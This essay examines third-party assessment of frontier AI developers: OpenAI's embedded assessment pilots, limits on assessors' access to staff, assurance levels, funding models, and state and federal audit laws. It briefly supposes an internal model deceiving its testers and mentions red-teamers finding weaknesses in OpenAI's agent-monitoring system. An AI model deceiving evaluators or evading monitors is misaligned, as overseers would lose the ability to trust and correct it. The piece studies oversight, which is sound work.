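Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms. Transluce's staff can request more access during the assessment, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

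Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about that model. If Transluce found that the model deceived its testers far more often than the released ones do, the board committee would learn of it, but the public report would cover only the released models. The public report therefore leaves out the period before release, when outsiders already know least.

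OpenAI also decides which tests Transluce sees. Transluce could miss the most alarming results even if nobody meant to hide them, because staff tend to share their most polished work.

### What the assessors may hear from staff

Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Managers would therefore know who had spoken.

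The terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* also restrict what Apollo can publish. It can publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline. Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions, but could not publish the story.

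The rule has a sensible purpose, because employees can be mistaken and assessors shouldn't publish rumors. But a company that skipped a test may have no record of skipping it. At NASA and Boeing, some of the best evidence was what staff said about schedule pressure, and an overseer who couldn't use those accounts would have missed it.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx said employees were important because they point out what outsiders have missed.

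Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired were even more critical. They had worked closely with outside investigators on the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI apparently fired them for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he had watched auditors haggle over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised them. These former employees have a grievance, but the published terms support their main point. Their dismissal, whatever the reason for it, may also discourage remaining employees from speaking freely.

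Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) added that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article bases this criticism on Apollo's own announcement.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to get the company to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving "deep access" to the tools and models that matter most for judging its safety claims.

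The reply is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but it doesn't explain why the company promised something else in September. The most important gap may be that, as thezvi pointed out, none of the four assessments is about whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could complete the agreed work without learning whether a manager had waived a required test.

Narrow assessments can still be useful. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from the research group Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March had the same result. Both companies let the testers try to break a specific system.

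### Levels of assurance

Companies describe very different arrangements as independent assessment, so readers need a way to tell them apart. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they can justify.

| Level | What the auditors do | What they can establish |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine particular systems for a limited time, with some non-public information | Specific claims hold up, if the company has been honest about the rest |
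| AAL-2 | See more, and look at the company's practices as well as its systems | The company's procedures work broadly as described |
| AAL-3 | Rely much less on the company's word, with deeper and longer access | Important omissions are unlikely |
| AAL-4 | Verify continuously, with methods designed to withstand deception | The claims are true even if the company has tried to mislead the auditors |

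By this measure, Transluce's six-week pilot is probably at the first level. METR's arrangement at Anthropic may reach the second, because the team can look at practices and incidents across the company. Neither is close to the fourth level, which would matter most if governments or rival companies had to trust one another to keep to a pause.

The levels describe how well an auditor can check a claim, but they don't guarantee that the claim is worth checking or that the auditor will report the findings honestly. An AAL-3 audit could establish with great confidence that a company had kept a promise, even if the promise was too vague to mean much. Gujarat's auditors had good access but still filed false reports.

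### A pooled fund

Anthropic pays Faculty, its independent evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that when the company announced this arrangement, it also said that pooled or government funding would be better. Under a pooled system, each developer would pay into a common fund according to a formula, and somebody else would choose and pay the assessors. This is close to the scheme that worked in Gujarat.

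The pooled fund would make an assessor less dependent on any one company. If six developers each paid in $20 million a year and one left after a damning report, the fund would shrink from $120 million to $100 million, whereas an assessor paid directly by that developer would lose the whole fee. But several companies might leave together after a bad year, so the fund would be secure only if payments were compulsory. As of December 2026, the fund is only a proposal.

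METR's solution is to rely on donations and accept no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. In August it said it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Companies can't threaten to cut METR's fee, but they can still withdraw access, which would leave it with much less to assess. A pooled fund would not solve that problem unless the body running it could also require companies to give assessors access.

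### What the law requires

This activity is voluntary except in Illinois, where SB 315 requires yearly audits of AI developers. The law creates demand for auditors, who have until 2028 to prepare for the first audits. If developers can choose and pay their own auditors, however, they may be tempted to look for lenient ones, as Gujarat's factories did.

A yearly audit will also have many models to cover. According to METR's November assessment, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. At that pace, a developer would train about nine models between yearly audits, and several could be obsolete before an auditor saw them. The audit will therefore work best as a check on whether the company followed its rules throughout the year.

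The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would create licensed verifiers, private organisations that would need official approval to assess developers. Licensing has an advantage over a simple audit requirement because a verifier that approved unsafe practices could lose its whole business. How well this works would depend heavily on whether the developer or the licensing authority picks the verifier for each job. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in the autumn, was a variation on the act that thezvi considered stronger in some respects and weaker in others. He was not sure it would be better than no federal law, since it would have overridden so many state rules.

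As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have allowed the state's attorney general to designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence in some lawsuits. This would have given companies a reason to volunteer, but also to seek out the easiest certifier, and it would have made it harder for people harmed by a certified model to win in court. Another Californian bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken complaints about their misconduct.

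Bills that had not become law expired when the legislature's two-year session ended in November 2026, so a company or auditor should check each bill's outcome before relying on it. Newsom's recommendations that month included compulsory independent testing, which suggests that California did not yet require it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the widest reach but the least force, because it is voluntary and nobody can fine a company for ignoring it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September. Anthropic says they promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI has cited its four November agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord, and thezvi thought it plausible that the agreements were enough to meet those commitments. If so, a company can keep its promise by inviting in assessors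 of its own choice for a few weeks.

### Auditors, methods and secrets

Even a well-designed law would need qualified people to carry it out, and there are not many. If each of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index had a year-round team of six and a second team of the same size to recheck its work, the teams would need 108 people who understand frontier models well enough to question the staff who build them. METR is already working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a rule against serving two companies at once would protect secrets but force one of them to find another evaluator.

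Money is probably not the main constraint. Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least $400 million a year between them. Experience takes longer to acquire, and the people who have it can earn far more at the companies they would audit. This is a good reason to start with the largest developers and have other companies in the industry lend specialists, as nuclear plant owners do, but a weaker reason to wait, because auditors gain experience by auditing.

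The methods are also immature. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR staff and a third researcher had six days on site at OpenAI to investigate, and there were more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents involved. If the three had split these up and only read for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each item. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents instead. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

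Measurements can also differ widely. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Both figures could be right, since faster individual work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount, but METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine such evidence.

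This uncertainty is a serious objection to asking an auditor to certify that a model is safe, but much less of one to asking whether the company kept its promises. An auditor doesn't need a mature science of AI to find out when a test ended, who signed a waiver or how much computing power the safety team received. Anthropic left the filters off its contractors' conversations for eleven months, the sort of lapse that a competent person with access to the settings could have found.

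Trade secrets are the hardest of the three problems, because the information that reveals a danger may also be what a rival wants. Companies have some reason to fear leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator with access to several developers would be an attractive target for spies.

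A company can protect its secrets without being the only judge of what to remove. It could let a third person settle disputes over redactions, or give the full report to a regulator that can keep it confidential. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce is a partial step, since the unredacted findings go to a board committee, but that committee still belongs to the organisation that controls OpenAI. Redactions could also expire. A training method that gives Anthropic an advantage today may be common knowledge in a year, and releasing the evidence then would at least let outsiders check whether METR had been right.
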